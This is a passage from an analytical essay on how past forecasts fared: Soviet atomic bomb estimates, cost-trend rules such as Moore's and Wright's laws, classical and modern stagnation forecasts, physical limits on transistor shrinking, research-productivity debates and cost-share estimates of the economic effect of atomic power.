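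The physicists at the CIA therefore made much the same mistake as Groves when they reasoned from industry and materials. This suggests the method mattered more than the training, though engineers on the same staff may have influenced them. Steury suggests instead that scientists used to hard data may have been reluctant to rely on reports from secret sources, in which case their training did matter. He also suggests that the office gave the Soviet bomb too little attention, since none of its roughly 80 formal estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to it.

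### Secrets, acquaintances and interests

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves was both the best-known engineer among the forecasters and the person with the most secret information, so we can't tell from his record whether his engineering background or his access to secrets explains his forecast. Few others knew how much of the world's known uranium he controlled. That information was accurate, but it made his forecast worse because it encouraged him to think he could keep the Soviets short of ore.

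Access to information also explains some of the differences among physicists, since Compton and Oppenheimer knew more than most and gave longer estimates than Szilard. But Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave a short estimate. Compton and Oppenheimer were also speaking in 1948, and three years without a Soviet test may have reassured them.

The two professions had also met different Soviets. Physicists had worked with first-rate Soviet colleagues before the war, such as Peter Kapitza, who spent more than ten years at Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford. DuPont's managers had met the mechanics at the Moscow ammonia plant. Each group may have judged the whole country by the people it had met, so their forecasts may have differed because of their experience rather than how they reasoned.

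Institutions had reasons to prefer some dates over others. The Air Force, which would deliver America's atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon. The Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected one later. Marginal Revolution names the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right, but this is poor evidence of skill, because the Air Force had a reason to predict an early date whatever the evidence showed.

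The scientists also had an interest in how long the American monopoly was expected to last. Houghton notes that those who warned against complacency generally wanted international control of atomic energy, and the case for it was more urgent if the monopoly would be short. Officials who hoped to keep the monopoly had a reason to expect a long one. These motives are another possible explanation for the gap between Groves's forecast and the scientists', though they don't prove that anyone adjusted a forecast to suit their interests.

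### What "five years" meant

Gordin calls the ambiguity of "having the bomb" the problem of specification. The phrase could mean knowing how to make a bomb, running a reactor, producing the material, testing a bomb, building a stockpile or being able to strike the United States. Most forecasters didn't say which they meant. The executives' estimates were about plants, while Bush was thinking of large stockpiles. In Time's summary, Bethe and Seitz expected almost any industrial nation to be able to start producing bombs in about five years. The second Soviet test came only in September 1951, so Bethe and Seitz's date looks more accurate as a forecast of production than of a first explosion.

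Vagueness also made it easy to agree. Many people said "five years", and the agreement was reassuring even though their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted. Gordin adds that the number stayed the same as time passed. "Five years" meant 1950 when said in 1945 but 1953 when said in 1948, so a forecaster who kept repeating it moved the date by three years, perhaps without noticing.

After the test, both officials and scientists defended their forecasts. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* quotes the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, as denying that the agency had been taken by surprise, because it was wrong by only a "few months". He was measuring from the CIA's earliest possible date, but the error was nearly four years from the date it had called most probable. The chemist Harold Urey told Time that scientists were "never so sorry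 in our lives that we were so right", although several of their best-known forecasts had also put the bomb too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *USSR and the Bomb*, a newsletter article from October 1949, admitted that nearly everyone, the federation included, had at first taken the test as confirming what they already believed.

A crude rule would have been more accurate than most of the forecasts in the table. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and a forecaster who allowed the Soviets the same time from Hiroshima would have predicted a bomb in early 1949, about six months too soon. The rule was harder to choose then than it is now, because the only other precedent was Germany's failure and nobody in Washington knew when the Soviet program had started.

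## Extrapolating steady exponential trends: chips and energy technologies

Forecasters of the Soviet bomb had one earlier project to learn from, whereas people who forecast the cost of chips, aeroplanes or solar panels usually have years of records. Engineers often extend these records using the smooth-growth prior, the assumption that a quantity will keep changing at about its past percentage rate. They don't need to know what the next improvement will be, because the forecast assumes that improvements will continue at the usual pace.

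### Two rules for falling costs

The smooth-growth prior has two common forms. One is the general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time as p = p₀e^(−mt), where p₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years and m is the rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that solar modules have become about 10 percent cheaper each year since 1980 and cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. With m at 0.10, the forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt.

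Wright's law comes from a 1936 article by Theodore Wright on the cost of building aeroplanes. It relates cost to cumulative output: p = Bx^(−w), where p is the cost, x is the number of units ever made, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, which *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) calls the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20 percent, a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000. Reaching $10 takes just over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the original 1,000 units.

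Under Moore's law, solar panels will become cheap even if governments wait, whereas under Wright's law they will become cheap only if someone buys them while they are still expensive.

Past data rarely show whether Moore's law or Wright's law is right, because any technology whose cumulative output grows and whose cost falls at steady exponential rates obeys both. If cumulative output x grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−mt), eliminating t makes cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w equal to m/g. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit this explanation to an earlier researcher, Sahal.

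Vehicle batteries, for example, become 28 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grows by 60 percent a year, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. At that pace production doubles about every 18 months, so Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by 20 percent a year. Extrapolating cost over time, without considering production, gives the same prediction.

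The laws give different forecasts only when the growth of output changes. If cumulative battery production grew by just 10 percent a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall about 4 percent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 20 percent. Growth has to slow eventually. A battery pack cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and 26 more years of 20 percent annual declines would bring the cost down to 30 cents. The battery article's forecast for 2050 is $27. By its figures, that implies only four more doublings of cumulative output, which would take about six years at the present pace.

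### Moore's five points

Gordon Moore, a chemist by training, ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. His 1965 article, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, graphed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component in a given year. The graph had five points, one for 1959 and one for each year from 1962 to 1965. Over those six years the number had roughly doubled annually, from a single transistor to about 60 components. Moore extended the line another ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975, which was a thousandfold increase.

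The growth remained exponential for decades, but at a slower rate. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes a doubling time that lengthened from one year to 18 months and then to two years. Over twenty years, doubling every year produces about a millionfold increase, and doubling every two years about a thousandfold. Moore adopted the two-year figure in 1975. *The real cost of sequencing* credits Moore's law with accurately predicting a doubling every two years, but this is true only of Moore's 1975 revision.

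The forecast may also have been partly self-fulfilling because, according to the same article, the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development. A firm that expects its rivals to double their component counts on schedule has a strong reason to do the same. The long record of chips is therefore weaker evidence about industries that don't plan this way.

*The real cost of sequencing* also explains how growth can stay smooth for so long. Each innovation follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and the long exponential is the sum of many such curves. Extending the line meant betting that a new technique would arrive each time an old one levelled off, and at every stage some forecasters expected that none would.

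### Testing the rules on past costs

Moore's law could be a lucky case, so Nagy and colleagues tested six rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with cost records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each rule to the data before some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened afterward, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production, meant to capture economies of scale, did worse over short periods. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it.

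Sahal's explanation also held up. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of the two laws nearly always have the same sign and a similar size. In Nagy and colleagues' data, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium and refined sugar were among the most predictable products.

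Nagy and colleagues summarize the growth of error as 2.5 percent a year, a figure for the square root of the logarithmic error. The errors themselves are much larger, as in their forecast for electricity from household solar panels, made from data up to 2009. They expected a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

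Farmer and Lafond derived how forecast errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals last year's plus a steady trend and a random shock. The shocks have permanent effects, so they accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. With five yearly changes, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times that at one year. With 16, it is between six and seven times as large.

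They checked this with about 6,400 hindcasts on 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were larger than in this simple version because fast and slow years tend to come in runs. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable.

For solar modules, their formula gives about a two-thirds chance that the price in 2030 will be between 5 and 42 cents a watt, and about a 5 percent chance that it will be no lower than in 2013. The method's greatest advantage may be that it gives probabilities, which most old forecasts lack.

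The choice of technologies makes these results look better than a real forecaster's would be. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They made that choice after seeing the whole record, while a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude nuclear electricity. Its cost in the United States later rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades expert forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. Products that failed early are also likely to be missing, because both tests needed years of published prices.

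Researchers also disagree about the learning rates used in Wright's law. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce estimates for solar power that range from 10 to 47 percent. After five doublings, the lowest rate would leave 59 percent of the original cost and the highest would leave 4 percent. *The structure of technological learning* adds that even with an agreed rate, forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, depend heavily on whether learning is assumed to be shared across all countries and designs. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because higher output may lower costs, but lower costs also attract more buyers.

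### A hundred forecasts from 1967

Most published forecasts concern events rather than costs. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations as very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright scored them in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

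About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The pass rate was about 80 percent in computing and communications and no higher than 50 percent in any of the other eight fields. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict. That seems plausible, since anyone who expected computers to become much cheaper had good reason to expect businesses to use them widely, and there was no similar trend for hibernation. But each field had only about 11 forecasts on average, and those on computing may have been easier. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, so there is no baseline.

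Kahn and Wiener were certainly too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but rejects it, because they allowed for odds as high as five to one, or 83 percent, on a second list of "less likely" innovations. The forecasts on the first list should therefore have been more likely than that. Even their computing forecasts, which were their best, fell slightly short of this standard.

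Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but they could not explain why from their data. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but forecasts from experts were the most likely to describe something that did happen. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. This may be partly because the methods were used for different questions, since forecasters can use a quantitative method only where there is already a record to extend.

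### Cost models against energy experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It checks two kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019. The first kind comes from past expert elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys that ask experts for numbers and probabilities. The second comes from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, which Meng and colleagues ran as if from various past years, forecasting at most ten years ahead. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser.

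The models did better than the experts. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policy, markets and social pressure changed the whole energy sector.

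They also forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. The models gave lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, such as mass-produced solar panels, and higher costs for less modular ones.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' warnings against generalizing. The comparison covers few technologies over a short period, and some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost. The energy technologies are also correlated, so a single change in climate policy could have made most of the forecasts too high. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were slightly too low, which is a reason not to assume that trend rules are generally too cautious.

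Other forecasts of clean energy were much further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts on electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. A summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* says that models of climate and the economy assumed solar costs would fall by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, but they fell by about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, the assumed rate would reduce costs by 23 percent and the actual rate by about 80 percent. Many of these models also assumed a minimum price, and actual prices repeatedly fell below it.

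Social pressure may lead experts to make more cautious forecasts than the trend implies. Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years, even though solar power had already seen such a fall.

A reasonable defence of the experts is that nobody asked them the right question. Gambhir and colleagues examined a review of 13 elicitation studies, all of which asked what a technology would cost under different levels of research funding. None discussed how costs would change if governments and firms bought much more of it. Many laboratory researchers may know how efficient a solar cell could become without knowing how cheaply a large factory could make it. Gambhir and colleagues report that elicitation specialists therefore advise interviewing people from industry and markets as well as academic researchers.

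This defence explains only part of the difference. Models that extrapolate cost over time also contain no information about future policy, yet they were among those that beat the experts. Experts who were unsure how much governments would buy could also have given wider ranges. But we can learn little about professional training from the comparison, because it compares people with formulas. Engineers have known about learning curves since the 1930s, and this knowledge evidently did not ensure that experts relied on them.

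A more recent method gives experts a task they do better. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a design was and how much each installation had to be customized, then took learning rates from existing technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

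### New curves and new uses

Sievert and colleagues' method helps with a technology that is too new to have a price history, but only once someone has designed it. Trends in the cost and power of explosives contained no sign of fission. A trend rule can also miss a change in an existing technology. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching payloads into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that learning became faster around 2010. The statistical test that shows this needs data from after the change, so a forecaster in 2009 would have extended the old, slower curve. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest and least steadily of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, would have been even harder to forecast.

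Predicting a product's cost, even perfectly, is not enough to predict how people will use it. In 1956 solar cells cost $256 per watt, and their first practical use, two years later, was to power a satellite. Someone who correctly forecast the next fifty years of prices would still have had to predict that people would put solar panels on their roofs, and at what price they would start. Demand also depends on much besides price. Quartz reports that the costs of renewable energy fell faster than experts had forecast, but climate politics and opposition from established energy companies held back its adoption.

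## Expecting diminishing returns: stagnation forecasts and the limits of chips

Engineers who extend a cost trend expect progress to continue, but for two centuries prominent economists have often forecast that growth would slow or stop, usually citing diminishing returns. That phrase covers three different claims, which go wrong in different ways.

### Three claims under one name

In the textbook sense, diminishing returns means that adding more of one input raises output by less and less while the other inputs stay fixed. If the tenth labourer on a farm adds 20 bushels to the harvest, the eleventh may add only 18, because the land is the same size. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it yields a forecast only if the other inputs will in fact stay fixed.

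A separate claim is that new ideas become harder to find. People make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Progress then slows unless the amount of research grows.

"Diminishing returns" also describes a single technology leveling off near a ceiling, the top of its S-curve. Propeller aircraft neared their maximum speed in the 1940s, but knowing this would not have helped a forecaster predict jets.

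### Land and coal

David Ricardo applied the idea of diminishing returns to farming in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817). He argued that farmers cultivate the best land first, so a growing population has to get its food from worse land, where each bushel takes more labour. Food prices rise, employers have to pay higher wages, and profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest. Economists called this the stationary state. John Stuart Mill, writing in 1848, thought that profits in a rich country were usually within "a hand's breadth" of it, and he was inclined to welcome it.

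Thomas Malthus had put numbers to a related argument in 1798. An unchecked population could double every 25 years, while food could at best increase by a fixed amount over the same period. After 225 years, the population would have grown 512-fold and food at most tenfold. Malthus thought want, disease and late marriage would prevent this by holding the population down, and that labourers could therefore never be much better off for long.

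All three treated the land that fed Britain as nearly fixed and expected farming to improve only slowly. Over the next century yields rose, and railways and steamships brought grain from the North American prairies. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, and real wages rose too. Towards the end of that period couples began to have fewer children. Ricardo and Mill had both said that better methods and imported food would postpone the stationary state, but they underestimated how much methods could improve and imports could grow. None of the three gave a date, which makes their forecasts hard to score.

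In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons noted that Britain used 83.6 million tons of coal in 1861 and that consumption was growing by 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, Britain would burn 2.6 billion tons in 1961 and about 100 billion tons over 110 years. A leading geologist had estimated that Britain had about 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that the growth had to stop within a century. He thought that deeper mines would make coal more expensive and that industry would move to countries where it was cheaper, such as the United States. He did not expect Britain's coal to run out.

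Jevons was right that coal output would stop growing. British output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, a little over half of what it would have been with steady growth of 3.5 percent. But British incomes kept rising long afterward, which Jevons did not foresee because he assumed that industry would remain as dependent on coal. He dismissed petroleum as scarcer and less certain than coal. He also argued that more efficient engines would increase the use of coal by making power cheap enough for new purposes. That argument is still used today, and it was sounder than his view of oil.

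### Hansen and Gordon

Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, worried about spending rather than production. In December 1938 he told the American Economic Association that investment depended on population growth, new territory and new industries. He credited population growth with some 60 percent of American capital formation in the later nineteenth century, but the population had grown only about half as much in the 1930s as in the 1920s. The frontier had also closed, which left new industries, whose growth he thought followed an S-curve. When an industry such as railways or cars matures, he argued, the economy stagnates unless another of similar size replaces it, and he saw none. He called this secular stagnation, meaning that it would outlast any ordinary slump.

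War spending ended mass unemployment within a few years, and the birth rate rose sharply after the war. The car industry also grew, with Americans registering more than twice as many motor vehicles in 1960 as in 1938. Hansen had read the trends of his decade correctly, but he wrongly treated a low birth rate and a pause in car sales as permanent.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University has a better record. In 2000, at the height of internet enthusiasm, he argued in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that the internet was less important than electricity or the internal combustion engine. He based this partly on diminishing returns. Computing power was growing exponentially, but each user still had the same number of hours in a day, so a faster word processor added little to what the first one had done. He also found that the recent revival in productivity was confined to durable goods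 manufacturing, a sector that made up about 12 percent of the economy, and was strongest in computers.

For the next four years this looked wrong. American productivity kept growing by about 3 percent a year until 2004, even after investment in computers had collapsed, and shops and other services shared in the gains. Then growth fell by roughly half and stayed low for well over a decade. In his 2016 book, Gordon treats the years from 1996 to 2004 as a blip. His critics could answer that nine years is a long time for a blip, but he was nearer the truth than those who expected the boom to last.

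His 2012 paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* went further. Gordon assumed that innovation would continue at the pace of the previous two decades, then subtracted the effects of six "headwinds", including an ageing population, inequality and debt. He concluded that growth in consumption per person for the bottom 99 percent of Americans could fall below 0.5 percent a year for decades. Most of his pessimism came from the headwinds, whose effects he estimated by judgement, rather than from any exhaustion of ideas. Output per person grew by more than 1.5 percent a year between 2012 and 2019, well above his figure. That doesn't refute his forecast, which excludes the top one percent and covers several decades.

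### The smallest possible transistor

Like economists, engineers and physicists mistook a temporary constraint for a permanent one. They did so with the transistor, the switch from which chips are built, and some claimed that physical law set the limit.

Wallmark and Marcus (1962), in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, announced an "absolute lower limit" to the size of a device. Working at the laboratories of RCA, an electronics company, they considered random variation in the impurities that make silicon conduct, manufacturing precision, heat, and damage from cosmic rays. They concluded that for a computer with 100,000 components to run for a month between failures, each device had to be at least as large as a cube about 10 microns (10,000 nanometres) on a side. Devices then being planned were already close to this size.

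The spacing between neighbouring transistor gates is now about 48 nanometres, some 200 times smaller. One of the limits that Wallmark and Marcus called fundamental, manufacturing precision, reflected only what factories could do in 1962. They also assumed, as their title says, a "nonredundant" machine, which has no spare parts and no way to correct errors, so a single failed component can stop it. They suggested redundancy as a remedy, and computers now routinely detect and correct errors in memory. Their paper reads better as a warning about one way of building computers than as a forecast of where miniaturization would end.

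A few years later, Carver Mead of Caltech and his student Bruce Hoeneisen used physics to reach a very different answer. Mead told Courtland, in *Q&A*, that Gordon Moore had asked him how far electron tunnelling, in which electrons leak through barriers that should stop them, would limit the size of a transistor. Mead and Hoeneisen concluded that transistors could shrink to 150 nanometres without new materials, as long as voltages also came down. According to Mead, this was about a hundredth of the size anyone had thought possible. They first presented the work in 1968 and published the numbers in 1972.

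The same year, IBM researcher Robert Keyes examined the limits on wires instead. *Physical problems of small structures in electronics* (Keyes, 1972) found that the resistance of thin wires, and the tendency of a current to push their atoms out of place, would prevent conductors from shrinking below "a few hundred angstrom units", or a few tens of nanometres. This forecast has proved far more accurate. According to the research organization imec, the current generation of chips has six wiring tracks in a cell 132 nanometres high, which leaves 22 nanometres for each wire and the gap beside it. Keyes's limit was therefore too high by a factor of perhaps two or three, after half a century in which chipmakers also changed the metal they used for wires. Keyes (1975) acknowledged the uncertainty in *Physical limits in digital electronics*, which describes his wider survey of limits as an attempt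 to guess at many unknown parameters.

*The Future of Solid-State Electronics* (Keyes, 1992) looks back over three decades of such forecasts. Inventors had often found a way around a proposed limit, but two limits had lasted. One, proposed by Edward Johnson, is that the voltage a transistor handles multiplied by the highest frequency at which it can amplify cannot exceed about 200 billion volts per second in silicon. At one volt, this allows about 200 gigahertz. Johnson's limit may have lasted because it restricts only the combination of voltage and frequency, leaving designers free to trade one for the other.

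The other limit was Hoeneisen and Mead's. Parts of a transistor at different voltages need a thin layer between them that holds no mobile charge. The layer's thickness w is given by w² = 2εV/(Ne), where V is the voltage across it, N the concentration of impurities, e the charge of an electron and ε a property of the material. To halve w at the same voltage, a designer has to quadruple N, which doubles the electric field in the layer. If the field becomes strong enough, electrons break through the layer. Keyes would not call even this limit fundamental, because it depends on the material, and silicon carbide would allow much thinner layers.

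Keyes also identified the constraint that would matter next, which was heat. Halving every dimension of a circuit fits four times as many components in the same area. If the voltage stays the same, each component uses half as much energy per operation, so the heat per unit of area doubles. Chips in 1992 already gave off ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a cooking surface. Keyes thought cooling would not become a limit soon, and it did not until the mid-2000s, when heat stopped processor clock speeds from rising, although transistors continued to shrink.

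The industry has continued to forecast an end to chip shrinking. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes the chipmakers' 1999 roadmap, which warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005 because nobody knew how to manufacture what would be needed. Two years later, the next edition reported that progress was still accelerating. In 2007, Intel helped keep it going by replacing the silicon dioxide that had insulated transistor gates for decades. Moore called this the most significant change to the transistor since the 1960s, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*.

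A later forecast has done better. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports that in the late 2010s, engineers working on a successor to that roadmap expected conventional shrinking to end by about 2024, with the channel that carries current through a transistor stuck near 12 nanometres. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports that the company's researchers have since made good transistors with gates as short as 6 nanometres, but only in the laboratory. In production, the spacing between gates has nearly stopped falling. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* shows it falling from about 48 nanometres to 42 around 2030, then staying there until the mid-2030s. Imec expects further gains to come mostly from shorter cells and from stacking transistors on top of each other. Multiplying its cell heights by its gate spacings gives a basic cell area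 about 3.2 times smaller in 2038 than now. At that rate, density would double roughly every seven years, compared with every two years under Moore's law.

### More researchers for the same progress

The best evidence for expecting diminishing returns concerns ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2020, start from an identity:

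growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For chips, it measures growth by the number of transistors on a chip, which rose at a steady 35 percent a year. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. Other ways of counting the industry's spending give a fall by a factor of between 8 and 26. The estimate for Intel alone, a factor of 347, is much less informative because Intel was a tiny firm in 1971.

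Chip density can therefore keep growing at a steady rate while research productivity falls sharply. Density doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, and the industry supplied the extra research effort each doubling required, about 14 percent more than the one before. If difficulty depends only on the density already reached, and firms had kept research at its 1971 level, the same figures imply about ten doublings by 2014. Chips would have become a thousand times denser instead of three million times, and the latest doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

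A forecaster who accepts all of this still has to forecast research effort. If research on chips kept growing at its old rate, so would density. If research grew half as fast, the doubling time would eventually settle at about four years. An observer in 1971 who foresaw exactly how hard the work would become, but assumed a constant number of researchers, would have made the same error the classical economists made about land, and would have been wrong by a factor of about three thousand.

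Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for progress against cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined. The totals for the United States do not support the idea that the economy as a whole escapes this pattern because new technologies replace those that level off, as semiconductors followed electric power. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

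The measure does mix two of the three claims. If many researchers work on the same problem at once, some duplicate each other's results, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find, just as output per labourer falls on an overcrowded farm. Bloom and colleagues assume that doubling the researchers doubles the ideas. They note that research productivity would still decline if they halved the growth rate of research effort to allow for duplication, an adjustment they consider extreme. Effective chip research would then have grown about fourfold instead of 18-fold.

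### Ideas or growth

Critics have mostly attacked Bloom and colleagues' definition of one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If a plant-breeding team of constant size adds one bushel per acre to corn yields every year, its productivity is falling by this definition, because one bushel is a shrinking share of a rising yield. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and the OECD treats this choice of metric as central to the dispute. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point to an admission in the original paper that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection is a good one for judging scientists' talent, but it matters less for forecasting, since anyone who extends an exponential trend needs to know how much research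 effort it takes to sustain it.

Newer estimates based on data from firms are more hopeful about research. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked research spending, patents and growth at American firms over more than four decades. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady. The growth not explained by patents declined. If patents are a fair count of ideas, the slowdown has causes outside research. That is a large assumption, because firms also file patents to block rivals. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

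Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), quoted in himaginary's *研究開発の収益の上昇* (2025), found that a marginal increase in research now raises a firm's productivity by a considerably greater proportion than it used to. They measure productivity through revenue, which a firm can gain by taking customers from competitors, so the return to one firm may exceed the return to the economy. Their finding could therefore be true alongside those of Bloom and colleagues. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews complementary evidence from other papers and still finds that technological improvements generally take more and more research.

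The disagreement affects what to expect from AI systems that do research. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, and AI could supply many of them. If Fort and colleagues are right, whatever has been limiting growth at firms that already have new ideas could also limit the gains from a large supply of them.

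## Sizing effects by cost shares: economists on atomic power

Economists who studied atomic power after 1945 wanted to know how much richer a country would become if reactors worked. Economists usually answer such questions with cost-share reasoning, which multiplies an activity's share of the economy by the saving within it. The result is an effect forecast, but it depends on a capability forecast because it requires an estimate of what the new technology will cost.

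### A share times a saving

Suppose electricity accounts for 2 percent of national income and its cost halves. If people use as much electricity as before, the country can supply it with half the labour, fuel and equipment. The freed resources are worth 1 percent of income, so putting them to other uses raises income by about 1 percent, and even free electricity would raise it by only 2 percent.

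The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. Hulten's theorem can be written as:

growth in output ≈ sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's productivity growth)

The formula uses sales because cheaper electricity also lowers costs for the smelters and factories that buy it. Economists call the ratio of sales to GDP a Domar weight, after Evsey Domar. Around 1947, Domar was nominally a member of the Cowles Commission, a group of economists in Chicago. He later recalled his colleague Jacob Marschak discussing "the economics of free (atomic) energy" during that time (Domar 1982).

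The theorem is exact only for very small changes. For a change as large as halving the cost of electricity, the gain depends on how people respond. If they double their use and still spend 2 percent of income on it, the gain is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. The same formula gives no upper limit on the gain from free electricity, so the 2 percent ceiling holds only if people's use of electricity stays fixed.

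The theorem also assumes an efficient economy, in which labour and capital already go where they are worth most, so moving a little of either brings no extra gain. In an economy with monopolies or mass unemployment, the effect could be larger or smaller than the formula gives. Economists still rely on the formula, and Daron Acemoglu has applied it to AI.

### Cheap fuel in an expensive plant

Sam Schurr divided the subject into two sets of questions in *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), one about the cost of atomic energy compared with other sources and the other about the economic consequences of using it. Isard followed a similar plan in *Some Economic Implications of Atomic Energy* (1948). He compared two cost estimates with the cost of conventional power, warned that the data were inadequate, and then discussed the effects on real output and where industries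 would locate.

The Cowles Commission's much larger study, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950), examined one by one the industries that might use atomic power, including aluminium, steel, cement, railways and home heating. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote the chapter *The effects of atomic power on national or regional economies*.

*Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a *Harvard Business Review* summary of the study, identified capital charges, rather than uranium or thorium, as a significant part of the cost of atomic power. In *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning* (1957), Richard Tybout of Ohio State University expected atomic electricity to cost 7 to 10 mills per kilowatt-hour, a mill being a tenth of a cent. Fixed costs would make up half to two-thirds of the total, and uranium metal only about 0.02 mills. The price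 of uranium could therefore rise a hundredfold without ruining the prospects of atomic power.

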